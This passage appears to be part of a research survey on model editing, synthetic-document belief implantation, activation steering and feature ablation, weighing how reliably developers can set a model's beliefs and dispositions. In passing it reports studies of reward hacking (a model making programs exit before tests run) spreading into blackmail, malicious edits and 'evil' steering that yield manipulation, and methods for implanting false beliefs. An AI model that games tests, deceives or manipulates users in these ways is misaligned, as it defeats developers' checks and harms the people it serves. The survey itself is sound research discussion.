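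In the 2026 experiment, on a LLaMA 3 model with 8 billion weights, JNO scored 58–73% on the three measures of implied facts, while ROME scored 37–58%. On the two measures of facts that should stay the same, JNO scored 72% and 64%, while ROME scored 36% on both. These scores can safely be compared only with each other, because the 2023 averages come from a different protocol.

The improvement is real, but the consequences still do not follow from the edit. JNO writes the consequences into the model along with the edit, using a list, and Huang and colleagues gave the older methods the same lists. This supports the editor's claim to authorship, since someone who has listed what an edit implies has a fuller plan for the model to match, but it also shows how much of that plan the editor has to supply. Even with the lists, more than a quarter of the implied facts were wrong by every measure.

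### How the usual tests gave away the answer

RippleEdits tested the implications of edits that were presumed to have worked. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the edits themselves often fail. Editing methods had scored about 96% on the standard tests. Yang and colleagues used six methods to correct wrong answers from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, then asked it the same questions in the ordinary way. The methods' average success rate was 38.5%, with a range from 1.2% to 61.1%.

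When Yang and colleagues changed only the testing method on zsRE, an older benchmark, the average score across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8%, so harder questions do not explain the drop.

The older tests leaked the answer in two ways. One is teacher forcing, a practice borrowed from training. For example, the correct answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", which we can treat as two tokens, one for each name. Suppose the edited model would begin with "Pablo". Under teacher forcing, the tester marks that token wrong but puts "Horacio" in the text anyway, then checks the next token. If the model now produces "Coppola", it gets half credit for an answer it would not have given a user.

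The tests also leaked the length of the correct answer. They cut the model's output off after that many tokens, so anything after that did not count. One edited model, asked about April Fools' Day, produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The target was "April 1st", so a test that stopped there would have marked the output correct. Other models gave the right name and then kept repeating it.

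Yang and colleagues changed the conditions of the test separately on 3,000 questions. Their scores for a corrected version of ROME on Llama 3 can be put in order, with each row keeping the changes above it:

| Test condition | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, answer cut to length, credit for partial matches | 98.5% |
| Instructions placed before the question | 93.0% |
| No teacher forcing: the model continues from its own output | 85.1% |
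| A second model marks each answer right or wrong | 78.3% |
| The answer runs until the model ends it | 55.6% |

The last change lowers the score by almost 23 points, nearly three times as much as dropping teacher forcing does. The size of each drop would differ if the changes came in another order, but most of the inflation here seems to come from hiding what the model produced after the correct words.

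In 2026, editing methods were still being tested with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it predicts each next one. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that reason before they answer, reports teacher-forced scores near 100% in tests that never let the model answer freely or begin its reasoning.

A developer's reach has to include at least the question that the edit was about. An average of 38.5% on that question would fall below any reasonable threshold. The better methods, at around 60%, are harder to dismiss, but they still fail about four times in ten, which is too often for a developer to rely on them.

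### A thousand edits in a row

Developers rarely stop at one correction. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10% across three models. One method, based on fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%, while the other five averaged roughly 3%. Tests on smaller batches showed that success fell because new edits disrupted earlier ones and each new batch took hold less well than the last. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same collapse on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, where ROME fell from 57% for single edits to under 1% for successive ones. AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts each update to directions that earlier knowledge does not use, fell only from 38% to 28%.

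Persistence has since improved a good deal. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) present GLIME, which trains each new edit together with a few earlier ones. It also removes the part of each update that would interfere with the directions that earlier edits used, which is like requiring a new key in the two-dimensional case to have no overlap with an old one. GLIME also trains the model to prefer good responses to bad ones on unrelated prompts, so that it does not overfit to the edited answers.

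Jung and colleagues tested the model on free answers, without teacher forcing, after a sequence of about 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| The edited question | 60.4% | 83.0% |
| The same question reworded | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Questions that need the edited fact as one step | 7.9% | 18.4% |
| Unrelated questions | 20.9% | 37.9% |

GLIME's first two scores are far above what Yang and colleagues found for older methods, and they are evidence against the claim that edits cannot survive other edits. The third score matters most for reach. A model that names the new chief executive in four cases out of five, but can use the name in fewer than one in five multi-step questions, has learned an answer without much of what it implies. Selectivity is also poor.

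*CRANE* also reports edits that carry over to reworded and multi-step questions, by training the editing behaviour into the model. But the best results on multi-step questions come from methods that don't rely on changing stored facts. *MIRAGE* (2026, unrelated to the similarly named study by Yang and colleagues) describes a system that looks up new facts in a collection of documents at each step of its reasoning. With one edited fact, the system answered 68% of multi-step questions correctly using GPT-3.5 and 73% using Qwen2-7B. The comparison with GLIME is loose, because the models differ and GLIME was handling a thousand edits, but it agrees with what Cohen and colleagues found when they put the new fact in the prompt. Looking up a fact changes what the model reads but not its weights, so the old answer returns when someone removes the document.

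### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

One natural remedy would be to locate each fact more carefully before editing it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME should edit, and ROME worked, so the tracing seemed to have found the right layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. If storage were a guide to editing, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

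One complication is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less. Even there, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

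They suggest that a model builds up information gradually across layers, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit may therefore replace an answer without changing the weights that used to produce it.

So a developer can change a fact without knowing where the model stores it. This makes editing easier, but it also makes a successful edit poor evidence that the developer understood the mechanism. Baser and colleagues measured which other facts share activations with the one being changed, and that knowledge is more useful for predicting an edit's effects.

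### When nobody has settled what the edit implies

To score an edit's ripple effects, you need a list of what else should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that for many edits nobody could write that list. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational thinker should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new.

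Suppose a developer edits a model to hold that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed comparing such possibilities by their similarity to the actual world, but it is not clear which of these is most similar, or what probability the edited model should therefore give to Obama's being American. Much more ordinary edits raise the same difficulty. If the edit is that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other places the prime minister could live.

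Some edits raise possibilities too strange to list. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Edits also tend to lack the context that would help a person interpret them. A statement that the Space Needle is in London comes without a source and leaves open whether somebody moved the tower there or it was always there.

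RippleEdits also has this problem to a small degree. Cohen and colleagues suggest that moving Rome from Italy to France would change both the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum's country would have to change, but the language would not have to, since a city can become part of another country without its residents adopting a new language.

The argument has limits. The edit may leave Obama's and Trudeau's nationality undetermined, but they must share one, so a model that made Obama Canadian and Trudeau French would be wrong on any view. Most corrections developers want, such as the name of a new chief executive, describe something that has happened, so facts about the world determine their consequences even if the editor has not looked them up.

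Indeterminacy does not excuse the poor scores either. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from a controlled set of facts, and fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probabilities that a rational thinker should hold after each edit, so every question had a right answer. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

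Indeterminacy does affect the plan. Shepherd measures control by how often behaviour matches what the agent planned. A developer who has not decided what Obama's nationality should become has no plan for that question, so the model's answer can neither match the plan nor miss it. Adding "and whatever follows" to the plan covers the Colosseum, but not Obama's nationality, where nothing in particular follows.

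A novelist who never decides the colour of a character's eyes is still the character's author, so an incomplete plan need not prevent authorship. But the novel leaves the colour blank, whereas an edited model usually produces some answer when a user asks about something the editor left undecided. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model went on to describe him as known for "inventing the first vaccine". The editor's authorship covers Curie's new profession and any consequences the editor had in mind and the model got right. It hardly covers the vaccine claim, which the edit caused but nobody had planned.

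A single rule about thin evidence would settle many cases for a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty, but ROME cannot take a rule as its input. It takes one key and one value, and questions about a rare drug, a minor poet and an unopened file may have keys that barely overlap. The developer would have to make a separate edit for each question, and the model would still bluff on every question without one.

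## Whether an edit changes a conviction or only a form of words

ROME needs a separate edit for every question, so a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty might instead try editing the judgment behind its answers. Suppose an edit changes the model's completion of "Giving a firm answer on the strength of one small trial shows" from "confidence" to "recklessness". A person with this conviction would also object to firm answers described in other words, keep objecting when challenged, and give fewer firm answers. The edit has changed a disposition if the model does the same, but only a form of words if "recklessness" follows that one sentence and few others.

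### Moral judgments in GPT-2 XL

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, tried edits of this kind. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 edits across four ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by rules, utilitarianism by their effects on everyone's well-being, virtue ethics by the character they show, and care ethics by how they serve relationships. Each edit takes a statement made up of an action, a linking verb and a judgment, and replaces a common judgment with an unusual one. In one, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Few developers would want that change, but Ripa and Davies reason that a method able to overturn such ordinary judgments should also be able to make the changes developers do want.

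They made the edits in GPT-2 XL and recorded how often the new judgment became the model's top prediction. They tested each edit on its own sentence, on ten versions with a different linking verb, and on ten versions that reworded the action. Besides ROME, they tried SERAC, which sends relevant questions to a second model, and IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt. They also tried LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The scores are averages over the four theories, with 300 edits for each.

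| Method | Edited sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME almost always succeeded on the edited sentence, but its score fell to 0.27 when the action was reworded. Ripa and Davies attribute this to ROME's key, which they took from the last token of the action. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so the activations at that token cannot depend on later words. Changing "demonstrates" to "exemplifies" later in the sentence therefore leaves the key unchanged. "Bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key, so the edit affects that phrase only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

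So the 0.79 is weak evidence that the edit generalizes, because rewording the verb never tested the part of the sentence that ROME depends on. This problem is easy to miss with facts, since most rewordings of a question about the Space Needle keep its one usual name. But an action can be described in indefinitely many ways, and a disposition has to cover them all.

Ripa and Davies suggest that models may spread moral reasoning more widely across their weights than they do facts. That could be true, but ROME's results can be explained without it, since Meng and colleagues found the same kind of failure with facts when a prompt started from Seattle instead of the Space Needle.

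GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, was also small and already five years old when Ripa and Davies did the research in 2024. On a smaller set of more general actions, ROME scored 0.47 for reworded actions in Llama 2 7B and 0.30 in GPT-2 XL, so size seems to help, though the larger model still missed more than half. For care ethics and virtue ethics, the unedited model assigned roughly equal probability to the old and new judgments, so many of those edits had no settled judgment to overturn.

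### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Researchers can test an edit by rewording the edited claim, to see whether the edit covers enough sentences, and by negating it, to see whether the edit has the right content. Anyone who thinks that cheating shows creativity will reject the claim that it does not, so a model edited to hold that view should reject it too.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, ran this test on nine recent editing methods, using models with 7 and 8 billion weights. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed in this way on all four sets of facts. When Liu and colleagues instead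 edited the models with a sentence saying that her language is *not* English, the models still tended to give "English" when asked what it is.

Here too the key comes from the last token of the name, before the model has processed either "is" or "is not". Liu and colleagues also asked the models whether the new claim was true or false, which is a more ordinary task than completing a sentence that breaks off after "is not", and every method's score dropped substantially.

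Edits can also fail when a prompt mentions the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for cases where an edited model returns to its earlier answer when the prompt opens with a particular kind of text. That text can be as simple as a question that mentions the old answer, such as whether Joe Biden is the US president. A user who disagreed with a model's new judgment would naturally mention the old one.

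### From judgments to conduct

A developer who wants a model to hedge cares more about whether it hedges than whether it approves of hedging. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (not the Huang group that developed JNO) apply editing to conduct, which they call Behavior Editing. Some of their edits change a model's judgment of an action, as in *CounterMoral*, while others change its answers about what it would do. Asked how it would behave as a security guard who sees someone shoplifting, a model at first answers that it would stop the shoplifter and call the authorities. After a malicious edit, it answers that it would blackmail the shoplifter.

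Huang, Tan and colleagues tested models on 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, in three tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier tests whether a model can identify what is morally relevant, the middle one tests judgments in fairly clear cases, and the hardest has dilemmas such as a request to end a dying patient's life. On nine models with public weights, they tried instructions in the prompt, ROME, and a restricted form of fine-tuning. On 20 proprietary models, whose weights they could not change, they used only the prompt. ROME and fine-tuning were the most effective, whether the aim was to make a model's behavior benevolent or malicious. Newer proprietary models, such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, were less affected by malicious prompts than older ones.

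They claim that a single edit, such as one about a shoplifter, can change a model's accuracy on moral questions across many other scenarios. This seems to contradict *CounterMoral*, where a ROME edit often failed to carry over to the same action described in different words.

It is less clear that the editor controls that outlook. Huang, Tan and colleagues define the goal of Behavior Editing so that the edited model must answer exactly as before on every input outside the edit's scope, so a general shift caused by an edit to one scenario is a failure of selectivity. An editor who wanted a generally crueller model might be satisfied with that shift, but would have chosen only its direction. The model's judgments about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing and its judgments about duties the least, a pattern that an edit about shoplifting does not specify.

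The shift might also have a simpler cause, since the edits that Liu and colleagues tested made one word more likely almost regardless of the question. A model that gave every action the same verdict would score about 50% on moral questions with equal numbers of good and bad actions, so its accuracy would fall without any change in outlook. The extended version, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), reports that edits to Llama 3 8B hardly affected general abilities, including accuracy on yes-or-no questions, which stayed within about a point of its original 62.2%. But those checks tested knowledge and reasoning, so they could not distinguish a new moral outlook from a bias toward one answer.

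### Three tests of belief depth

It takes several kinds of test to tell whether an edit has changed a model's conviction or only its wording. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed such tests for factual beliefs in *Believe It or Not*. They use "belief" in a practical sense, and measure a belief's depth by how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

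One of their claims is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the standard temperature is 350°F. They examine three properties:

- Generality is whether the claim affects tasks that never mention it. They ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge. They tell the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and ask for its real view, have it look for errors in a text that assumes the claim, or set a second model to argue against it for four turns.
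- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements. They check this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by their activations.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, the refinement of ROME that worked better over long runs of edits. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. From this, a language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all presuppose the claim. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing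 the documents cost about $80 per claim.

The system prompt worked well on indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, and adding many more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help. After document training, the model usually passed all three tests. It used 450°F in its recipes and code, defended it in debate, and kept to it when given more time to reason.

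Document training was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, detected most of the false claims and missed only the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that this does not prove the model disbelieved the claims, since the probe may respond to some quirk of the documents.

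Developers can at least partly predict the exception, whereas they mostly cannot predict the results of targeted editing. On most measures, the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well a claim took hold.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it links a short subject to a short object, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut each universe context into single sentences before they could use the method. But a disposition to admit uncertainty would fit that format even less well than a story about cakes.

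A later comparison also favours document training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model that learned from such documents to treat as true any facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting belief gave way more readily under repeated push-back than one implanted directly by document training.

### Why diffuse training went deeper

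These results count against the hopeful view that editing lets developers specify what they used to leave to training. In Slocum and colleagues' comparison, editing a specified association changed the model less deeply than gradient descent on tens of thousands of documents did, and nobody chose which weights gradient descent would alter.

One of Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggests why. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many kinds there were. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect tasks. To predict a bakery manual, a cookery column and a repair log equally well, the model has to connect the oven temperature with the other things those texts discuss, whereas ROME only has to make one key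 produce one value.

The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues also trained with the smallest possible LoRA matrices, which make a rank-one change like ROME's. One pass through the documents gave weak results, but ten passes implanted the claims strongly. LoRA normally changes many matrices and ROME only one, so the two are not equivalent. Still, a simple change can implant a deep belief if it is trained on a wide range of examples.

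Training also does not guarantee that an edit changes more than the wording. In *CounterMoral*, fine-tuning one layer was the worst method, even on the edited sentence, while LoRA was the best on rewordings.

### Whether the documents specify the content

A defender of authorship can reply that developers specify content when they train a model on documents written for one stated claim. "Targeted" describes where a method changes the weights, not how exactly someone has decided what the result should be, so a method can change weights across the network and still carry out an exact plan.

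The universe context is such a plan. The developer can even use it to settle questions that Hase and colleagues showed an isolated edit leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might or might not change, and the developer can write down which. Slocum and colleagues also had a language model revise a set of poor documents. Making them more consistent with the developer's universe context, or having them state its content more directly, improved the results substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

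The same approach can affect values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents discussed, which is the reliability that Deery and Nahmias look for in a cause.

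The reply is mostly convincing. A developer who writes a specification has stated the rule and can check the model against it, whereas the earlier developer who fine-tunes on ten thousand hedging conversations leaves the model to infer the rule. But the developer who writes a specification does not write most of the training text. One synthetic conversation that Slocum and colleagues generated for the cake claim justifies 450°F by "molecular interactions in batter" and attributes the figure to a real textbook. Nobody decided that the model should learn those details. Training on synthetic documents can also make a model bring up the implanted subject where it does not belong, though developers can reduce this by mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists other known drawbacks, including damage to a model's capabilities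 and to the coherence of its preferences.

The reply also depends on training succeeding where targeted edits failed, so it cannot support a claim to authorship based on fact editing.

### When a model endorses a view and learns as if it did not

A model could hold a new belief about the world without changing its goals. A forum essay, *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, gives the hypothetical example of developers erasing everything a chatbot knows about where poisonous mushrooms grow. If its goal were to poison people, the chatbot could still tell users that foraging is safe and that warnings about it are a conspiracy. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and note that normative beliefs, about what is good or acceptable, remain an open question.

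Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a belief of this kind. Their subject is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before any test of it can run. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as resorting to blackmail. Earlier researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model, in a prompt used during training, that the hacking was acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could prevent it in advance.

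Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*. It endorsed the view when asked, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own hacking more favourably. Next they gave the model reinforcement learning on coding problems it could pass only by cheating. If the new view had replaced the old one, learning to cheat should have done little wider harm. Instead the model became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

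The documents had changed what the model endorsed, but when further training led it to cheat, it still began to behave badly in other ways, as if the old association between them remained. A second experiment suggests that this association was the obstacle. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not have. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model gave many more answers that judged actions this way. Documents at this scale could therefore form a new association, but they could not reliably override an old one.

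Both experiments used one model and one training environment, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that more or better documents might succeed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference to how models behaved in realistic tests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) surveys related work and cites some positive results, as well as weaker effects when a model has to resist active pressure.

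A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty may well face the harder of these two tasks. Much of what people write presents expertise in a confident tone, and a model that has learned to associate the two would need to unlearn that. Training on documents that praise hedging might produce a model that recommends hedging and defends it to a sceptical user. But if the model still associated expertise with confidence, later training on exam questions with short, firm answers could teach it to bluff about drugs.

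## Steering and ablation: changing a disposition or masking it

Activation steering and feature ablation change a model's activations while it runs, usually without changing its weights. They suit dispositions better than ROME does, because a developer can apply one change to every question instead of making a separate edit for each. But the old behaviour returns if anyone stops applying the change, so the developer may only have masked the old disposition.

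### Finding a direction and adding it

The standard way to find a steering direction, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of examples, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. If $a_i^+$ is the activation at one layer for the $i$-th example that shows the trait and $a_i^-$ the activation for its counterpart, the steering vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right).$$

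While the model runs, the developer replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose the layer has only two dimensions, and the developer records two questions, each answered once with doubt and once with confidence.

| | Doubtful answer | Confident answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | $(3, 2)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
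| Second question | $(3, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(2, 2)$ |
| Average | $(3, 1.5)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(2, 1)$ |

The steering vector is $(2,1)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the developer adds $(1, 0.5)$ to the layer's activation at each step of every new answer.

The vector captures whatever differed on average between the two groups, so accidental features of the doubtful answers, such as an apologetic tone, can carry over, as they can in fine-tuning.

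### Persona vectors

Persona vectors apply this method to character traits. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a procedure that needs only a trait's name and a short description. A language model uses these to write pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both prompts, and the developer averages the activations over each answer and subtracts one average from the other.

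The strength $\alpha$ works somewhat like a dial. In Lambert's account of a model steered toward "evil", a strength of 0.5 makes its advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 leads it to suggest manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Lambert also reports work by Feng and colleagues, who built ten vectors for the high and low ends of five standard personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly with the strength ($R^2 > 0.94$). Adding the vectors for "inventive" and "outgoing" raised the model's extraversion score by 1.13 but its openness by only 0.20.

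A developer can also use a persona vector to predict how strongly the trait will show in an answer before the model writes it. To do this, the developer measures how far the activation at the end of the user's prompt points along the vector.

A developer who could set a model's level of doubt by steering would come close to specifying it directly, which is what distinguishes editing from training. But Lambert reports that fine-tuning on examples of a personality works better than steering for setting a model's default character, and that AI companies rely on training.

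### How often steering works

A steering vector can work well on average and still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B toward 36 behaviours, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 new questions to test it. Each question offered two answers, and Braun measured how much steering moved the model's preference toward the one that showed the behaviour. Steering moved the preference the other way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

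Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, and no kind was clearly better. The directions of these vectors ranged from almost the same to nearly perpendicular (cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.07), partly because Braun took the activations before the model's answer for some and after it for others. The vectors tended to work on the same behaviours but often on different questions. Two developers trying to instil the same trait could therefore get similar average results but quite different models, depending on how they worded their prompts.

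Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested free-form answers instead. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, compared the results with telling the model to take on a role, and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
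| Misalignment, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to impersonate Marie Curie. That is encouraging for a developer who wants a model to doubt more, because doubt is more like a personality trait than an impersonation. But the steered answers were often poor. Averaged over all the behaviours, they scored 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers from Llama and GPT-4 scored around 80. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

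Stronger steering helps only up to a point. Most traits became more pronounced at low strengths, peaked, and then faded as the text became incoherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this by supposing that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region that later layers have learned to handle. A small push changes the trait while keeping the activation near that region, but a large one moves it so far outside that the later layers produce gibberish, which shows no trait.

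Can a developer tell beforehand which behaviours will respond? Bas and Novak found almost no correlation ($r = -0.045$) between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. But the size of the gap means little without the spread of the examples around it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide one by the other:

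$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, and its denominator is the sum of the variances of the positive and negative activations across all dimensions. In the two-dimensional case, the squared length is 5 and the variances sum to 2.5, so the ratio is 2. Across six newer models and 38 sets of questions, the ratio correlated with steering success at $r = 0.76$.

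To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the trait. In these activations, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector had recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). Similarly, Braun found that steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. In the table, for example, changing the second difference from $(2,2)$ to $(-2,2)$ would make the average $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the first difference and shorter than either.

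These measures help a developer predict which traits to try steering, but they help much less in predicting which questions steering will go wrong on. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested only multiple-choice answers, where a steered model cannot ramble.

### Whether the effect belongs to the labelled direction

Even a push in a random direction can change how a model writes. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) pushed Gemma 3 4B along 50 random directions at each of three layers. Depending on the layer, between 40% and 72% of these directions changed the text consistently enough to pass their filter for meaningful directions. Most of the effects followed no clear theme. Still, a developer who adds a "doubt" vector and sees more hedging has to check whether many other vectors would have done the same.

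Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, designed a test for this. They built a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, and added it to Qwen3-14B on 128 questions. Then they tried 960 comparison directions, each scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. A third were purely random, and another third were random mixtures of the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The researchers made the rest from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but chose at random which member of each pair to treat as positive.

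The real vector moved the model's preference by 4.23 on average. None of the purely random directions matched it, and 95% of them stayed below 2.35. But four of the 320 directions with shuffled labels moved the preference more than the real vector did, so the vector failed the strict standard Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

All four lay close to the real vector, with cosine similarities above 0.80. An extreme case shows why. If every pair differed by exactly $(2,1)$, randomly flipping the signs of some pairs would give a shorter vector along the same line, and rescaling would restore its length. Half of the shuffled vectors would match the real one, and the other half would point the opposite way. Shuffling is therefore a weaker control than it looks, and its failure here is not good evidence that something other than the vector's direction caused the effect. Among the shuffled directions,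 the effect closely tracked similarity to the real vector.

Luo and colleagues point out that a vector against sycophancy may be mislabelled and simply make a model oppose the user, which looks like honesty whenever the user is wrong. At least seven of the 128 questions also moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more, and improvements in accuracy did not carry over to new questions in the cases they checked. A vector can pass the full test, as one that switched output from English to French did on two models, but switching language is a much cruder change than making a model less sycophantic.

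### Removing a feature

Steering adds a direction chosen by averaging, while ablation starts from a list of components. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $f_j$ is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given token. To ablate feature $j$, the developer subtracts its contribution:

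$$h' = h - f_j d_j$$

If a feature for sounding authoritative has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activity of 3, ablation subtracts $(1.8, 2.4)$. It subtracts nothing where the feature is inactive. In that respect, ablation is more selective than steering, which adds the same vector whether or not the trait is present.

In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating a single feature "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to". They give two reasons. An autoencoder often splits one concept into several features, typically two or three by their estimate. The model may also carry the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one token what the developer removed at another.

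Suppose two features add 3 and 2 to a signal for authority, and the model answers confidently whenever the total exceeds 1.5. Removing either feature alone doesn't visibly change the model's behavior, because the other keeps the total above 1.5. A developer who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Danilov and colleagues found a case in which features work together. Two of Gemma's features are active when the model speaks as a character in a role or story, and mostly inactive when it speaks as an ordinary assistant. Steering against either feature made the characters sound more like the assistant, and steering against both had the strongest effect. The researchers don't claim to have found every feature involved.

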